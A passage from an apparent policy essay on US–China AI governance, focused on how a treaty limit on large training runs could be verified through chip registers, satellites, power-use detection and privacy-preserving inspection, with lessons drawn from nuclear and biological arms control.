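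Pakistan's own history, however, gave suppliers good reason to deny it some equipment. It built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the network of A. Q. Khan, one of its leading nuclear scientists, sold weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Under the treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons accepted inspectors and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could copy this bargain by promising computing power for medicine or education, and free tools for defending networks, to countries that accept checks on dangerous uses. Such a bargain would be difficult to keep, because the same chips can run a hospital's models and a police force's cameras.

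### Whether universal norms are worth having

Universal norms are useful because a runaway AI agent or an engineered virus can start in any country, and a rule that covers only rich democracies leaves out many of the places where it might be needed. Legitimacy also has practical value, because a government is more likely to report an embarrassing incident under rules it helped write than under rules set by a rival or supplier.

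By co-sponsoring the 2024 resolution, China went on record supporting a sentence on human rights and AI that its critics can now quote to Beijing. As the Helsinki Final Act showed, such a sentence matters more when someone regularly asks about it. The Global Dialogue does not review countries individually. The Human Rights Council does, every few years, and it last reviewed China in January 2024. But the United States left the Council in 2025 and skipped its own review that November, so it is badly placed to use the record its diplomats created.

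European critics worry that WAICO will weaken rights protections. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* includes one contributor's view that WAICO was built to normalise an alternative to rights-based governance, and that Serbia's membership should be "a wake-up call" for Europe. The same contributor judges China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. Given the 2022 vote on Xinjiang, two thirds of WAICO's members are very unlikely to approve strict limits on police surveillance.

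A weaker global text from WAICO would not change the EU's bans or the Council of Europe's convention. WAICO could still dilute international rules if governments use its text as an excuse not to join a stronger one, or if its technical standards gain the weight in trade law that ITU standards already have. Democracies should therefore probably worry more about WAICO's standards committees, if it sets them up, than about its declarations.

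Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together turn AI governance into a contest between two camps. They could easily do so, but boycotting the UN would leave other countries with fewer places to meet outside the camps. The American resolution of 2024 is the best evidence for taking part. The United States brought a draft, negotiated for three months, and got China to co-sponsor a stronger sentence on human rights than China had written itself. In 2026 the United States sent an adviser to Geneva and left others to decide what the Dialogue should discuss.

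Taking part would not require the United States to accept a global regulator. The same experts expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to an incident caused by an open-weight model. If the two governments ever agree on what counts as an AI incident, other countries could adopt the definition through the UN and use it when sending their own warnings, without joining Pax Silica or WAICO.

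## Verifying a limit on large training runs

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that no developer in either country would train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) without first notifying the other government and testing the model for dangers. The United States briefly had a similar domestic rule. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that a 2023 order by President Biden required companies to tell the government about planned training runs above that size and to disclose safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

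The two governments have not agreed to anything like a limit on large training runs. Such a limit is a useful example because a rival can see, count and measure the equipment a large run needs, whereas it can't check a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons in this way.

### The size of a run

Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers often use. In practice it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, because chips often sit idle while data moves between them. That is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips about 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes.

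Nvidia's later B200 is faster. A reasonable estimate is 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and 2.1 kilowatts per chip.

| Training run | Chip | Chip-days | Time on 100,000 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | H100 | 2.9 million | 29 days | 140 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | B200 | 1.2 million | 12 days | 210 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | B200 | 5.8 million | 58 days | 210 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations | B200 | 11.6 million | 116 days | 210 MW |

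The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The limit in this example would therefore already apply to some frontier models. Some developers also train with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the agreement would have to say how to count those operations.

A yearly inspection would do little to detect a training run that takes 12 days. Inspectors would need either equipment that stays on site or records they could check later.

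### What each side would check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four parts:

1. Confirm that chips did the work their operator declared.
2. Confirm that the finished model has the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
3. Confirm that known data centres did nothing else.
4. Confirm that nobody is using hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

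The second part needs common safety tests and a way to show that the tested model is the one the developer trained. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of evidence, each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself. The table combines these layers with other methods from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

| Method | What the checker observes | What it could expose | Readiness |
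|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The number of chips, with cameras to show that none leave | The site's size and layout | Usable now, given access |
| Security features in chips (layer 1) | Records of what a chip did, or roughly where it is | Models and data, if the protection fails | Needs research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps (layer 2) | Data passing between chips | Models and data, if the protection fails | Needs research, but can be added to existing chips |
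| Power meters and similar sensors (layer 3) | Whether electricity use fits the declared work | When and how hard the site works | Early prototypes |
| Re-running some of the work | Whether the declared code and data give the declared result | Models and data, to the site doing the re-run | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Slow data links | Whether groups of chips are too poorly connected to train together | Very little | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
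| Whistleblowers and interviews (layers 4 and 5) | What employees know | Anything an employee knows | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence (layer 6) | Satellite images, messages and informants' reports | Secrets unrelated to the agreement | Usable now, but hard to show to others |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of their verification methods needed years of research, though physical access could often make up for missing technology. According to Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, checking AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, reports that cryptographic proofs of training and devices for metering a chip's work "do not yet exist at governance grade".

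On-site inspection is the most familiar method, but it requires inspectors who understand frontier models. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reports that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also have to revise their procedures every year or two, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still mostly work.

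### Sampling the register

Each government would give the other a register of its AI chips. Suppose 5% of the registered chips are being used to break the rule and inspectors check 100 chips at random. Each check has a 95% chance of selecting a compliant chip, so the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. This holds whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million, provided that inspectors can recognise a violation whenever they check a chip.

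A chip doing permitted work today may have been training a prohibited model last week, so inspectors would do better to sample records of past work, which the operator must not be able to change. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, describes such a system for existing data centres. Random sampling reduces the amount of work inspectors have to check, and physical monitoring guards against missing equipment or leaks.

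Inspectors sampling a year's records would need more checks than in the 5% example. A million H100s do 365 million chip-days of work in a year, and a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take up 0.8% of that. With 100 checks, inspectors would find it 55% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, they would need about 380 checks, or about 3,800 if the register listed 10 million chips, which is still a tiny fraction of the records.

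Companies could also publish accounts of how they use their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job and the chip-hours it takes. It concludes that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100s, an error of 6% could hide 60,000 chips. If all of them worked on a single run, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in 48 days. Accounts with that margin of error could show a broad shift from research to serving customers, but they couldn't verify this limit.

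The agreement in this example is also harder to check than a complete pause in training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares inspections that confirm chips only run approved models (inference) with inspections that confirm training stays within a limit. Lui says checking a training limit is arguably more demanding, but it lets some training continue. That matters politically because neither government is likely to stop all training just to make inspection easier.

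### Chips missing from the register

Inspectors sample only registered chips. A government planning to cheat will use whichever route is less likely to get it caught, so a 99.4% detection rate on registered chips won't deter it if hidden sites usually escape notice. In the earlier payoff example, where a government caught cheating loses its whole advantage, deterrence requires at least a one-third chance of catching a violation, whichever route the government uses.

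Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips might be missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

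Satellites can find the largest data centres. A data centre above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One automated classifier recognised every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

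The table compares visibility with the time each site would need for a run.

| H100s at the site | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | No | 79 years | 9½ months |

If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, any single site that could reach it within a few months is large enough for satellites to see, unless it is well hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten say deliberate concealment might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If the limit is 10²⁴, satellites would miss many of the sites that could reach it.

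Technical progress makes the problem worse. Suppose the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of past progress in language models. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take less than 4 × 10²⁴, which 1,000 H100s could do in about 107 days. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover equally dangerous models, and each reduction would make satellites less useful.

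Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for data centers, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many sites. Few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make their high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could watch those factories' output, much as Soviet and American inspectors watched missile factories under the 1987 treaty. Tracking would miss chips already sold, and China would also have to open its own growing chip industry to inspectors.

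American building permits and company reports reveal a lot about data centres, which would give Beijing an initial advantage. Washington and its allies know more about sales of foreign chips to China, but smuggling makes their sales records incomplete. The agreement would also have to cover Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, or a training run in Malaysia might appear in neither country's register.

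Governments can limit an agreement to what they can check. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws lessons for AI from the American and Soviet dispute of early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and Moscow offered three. That August they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and went on testing underground. A limit at 10²⁶ operations would be a similar compromise, because it would leave out the smaller runs that are hardest to find.

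### Listening to the electricity supply

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power use alone could expose training by a determined state. Two studies from late 2026 give some reason for optimism.

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving models to customers doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the readings from a meter on a data centre's supply. Its detector recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

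Only one of eight simulated ways of disguising a run fooled the detector in most five-minute readings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised that way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%, which would lengthen a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days. Nobody has yet tested the detector on a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could set it off.

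*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a physical but much smaller test. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. Kimpson then mixed 188 episodes of forbidden training with permitted work. The detector caught all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

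One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate with confidence. If that rate were typical, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could check a sample of the chips, or respond only when many sensors raise an alarm together, as they probably would during a large run. Inspectors would also have to supervise the recording of permitted work, because the detector can fail without warning if those recordings include training.

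### The danger of showing too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection often prevents agreements. A government wants enough access to be sure its rival is complying. But an inspector who can confirm that a base has no forbidden missiles may also learn where the permitted ones are and how to destroy them. A deal is possible only if inspectors can get enough access to confirm compliance without endangering the side they inspect. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when Saddam Hussein feared that UN inspections would help the United States attack. American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy.

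Inspections carry a greater risk of theft for AI than for missiles, because an inspector with access to a frontier model could copy it. If an inspection gave China access to an American company's training code and model, the United States could lose much of the lead it wants to protect.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check a data centre without showing its contents to the other country. It relies on hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data behind them and that don't reveal the data:

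1. A gateway computes hashes of the data entering and leaving the data centre.
2. The foreign inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data, and can't swap in anything else because the hash would be different.
4. A separate facility that the inspectors trust repeats the work and reports whether it matches, without showing them the data.

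A simple optical splitter gives each side its own copy of the signals, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not built one yet. The design works only if data can leave solely through the gateway, so someone would still have to inspect the building for other connections.

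Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to repeat the work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a proof adds 70 to 95 times the normal computing cost, so proving one answer in a hundred would nearly double the total cost. FlashProve can help confirm which model is in use, but it doesn't prove how much computation went into training that model.

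Lawfare argues that software can inspect more safely than a person. Both sides can read a program before it runs and confirm that it reports only what they agreed, whereas a human inspector may remember whatever they see. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of check. They were willing partners from friendly countries, so their success is little evidence that the method would withstand a hostile government.

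These methods protect the model and its data better than they protect the data centre. Inspectors still have to know where the chips are, and in a war a complete register of them would be a list of targets. Registering the largest sites gives away little, since satellites can already see them. But each government would probably try to exclude its military data centres, and the other would then worry that a forbidden run was taking place there.

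Some Chinese and Western researchers are already working on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad commitments into claims that each side can check, and how to develop the tools in a way both trust. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it would profit if the government agreed.

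### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, shows the risk of leaving inspections out of a treaty. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but agreed to no routine inspections. A government that suspected another of breaking this promise could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

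The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that Soviet leaders created in the early 1970s and that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them.

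The strongest evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the network's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, the year Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. A violation on that scale had remained secret, or at least unproven, for well over a decade.

Governments later spent six years negotiating inspections for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. This was close to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Biology is especially hard to inspect because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and fits inside an ordinary building.

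An AI training run of 10²⁶ operations is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, but training would become harder to find as the computation it required shrank. The Soviet biological weapons program also suggests that governments shouldn't neglect whistleblowers while they wait for better sensors, although Vladimir Pasechnik spoke up only after he had reached another country.

### A stricter treaty and its enforcement

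The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a much stricter treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to control it. They accept that the political will for this doesn't exist.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a new run of that size would be illegal, though people could keep using existing AI. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with higher limits, one at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷.

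Owners would have to put any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single unmonitored group could hardly break the ban. But the same chips would reach 10²² in 18 days, so the authorities might miss some runs that need approval.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods could produce more capable models without more computation. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. The research restrictions would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because people can develop ideas without a data centre.

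An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, and could also impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could "disrupt" the development of superintelligence, and "disrupt" is broad enough to include sabotage.

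This might work against a small country that both powers opposed. It works much less well if one of the two powers cheats, because the other can't outvote it on a council of two and would risk war by attacking its data centres. The most believable penalty is that the other power would resume its own training. That deters a power that expects to be caught early, but does little once that power has the model it wanted.

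Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think an uncontrolled race would be worse. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is close, or that it would be that dangerous, has little reason to accept those drawbacks. The limit at 10²⁶ operations would have much smaller drawbacks because it lets developers continue after giving notice and testing their models. But it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model unless the governments also agreed on what to do when a model fails its tests.

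### Why surveillance is out of reach

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but police surveillance needs far less computing power. A large face-recognition program takes roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations to turn one face into a code that a computer can look up. If a city had 10,000 cameras that each recorded ten faces a second, six H100s could process them all. Even if finding the faces in the video took ten times as much work, the city would need about 70 chips, few enough to fit in a container. Many cameras can also do some of this processing themselves.

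Training the program also takes little computation. Going through 40 million photographs 20 times would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could do in less than two days. That is less than a millionth of the limit in this example, and less than a hundredth of the level at which the Institute's draft treaty would require approval.

Language models need more computation, but police can download a DeepSeek model instead of training their own. At the chip speeds used above, they could use such a model to process 100 million short messages a day on about 40 H100s. A training limit might require notice and safety tests before the model's release, but it would not restrict how police used the model afterwards.

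Lowering the limit wouldn't solve this, because whether surveillance is abusive depends on how police use it. A search for a missing child and a search for a protester involve the same calculation. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see who ordered the search, why, and what happened to the person afterwards. The inspector would need to read police files, which China would refuse to show and which contain private information about the victims. A hash could prove that nobody had changed a file, but not that the police had a good reason for opening it.

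Verification could increase surveillance. A register that listed each chip's users would let governments see who was doing what with AI, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They also mention better lie detection for interviews, which a police force could easily abuse. Both governments can reduce these risks by registering only large groups of chips and limiting the equipment's reports to what the agreement requires.

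Surveillance can also make a training limit harder to verify. An engineer in Shanghai who wanted to report a secret run would have to reach the inspectors without the state noticing. If the police read private messages and track people's movements, few engineers will try, and what the others say in interviews will be less reliable. The United States can negotiate a training limit without asking China to change how it polices people, but it should rely less on Chinese whistleblowers and more on inspections and on monitoring chips and power use.
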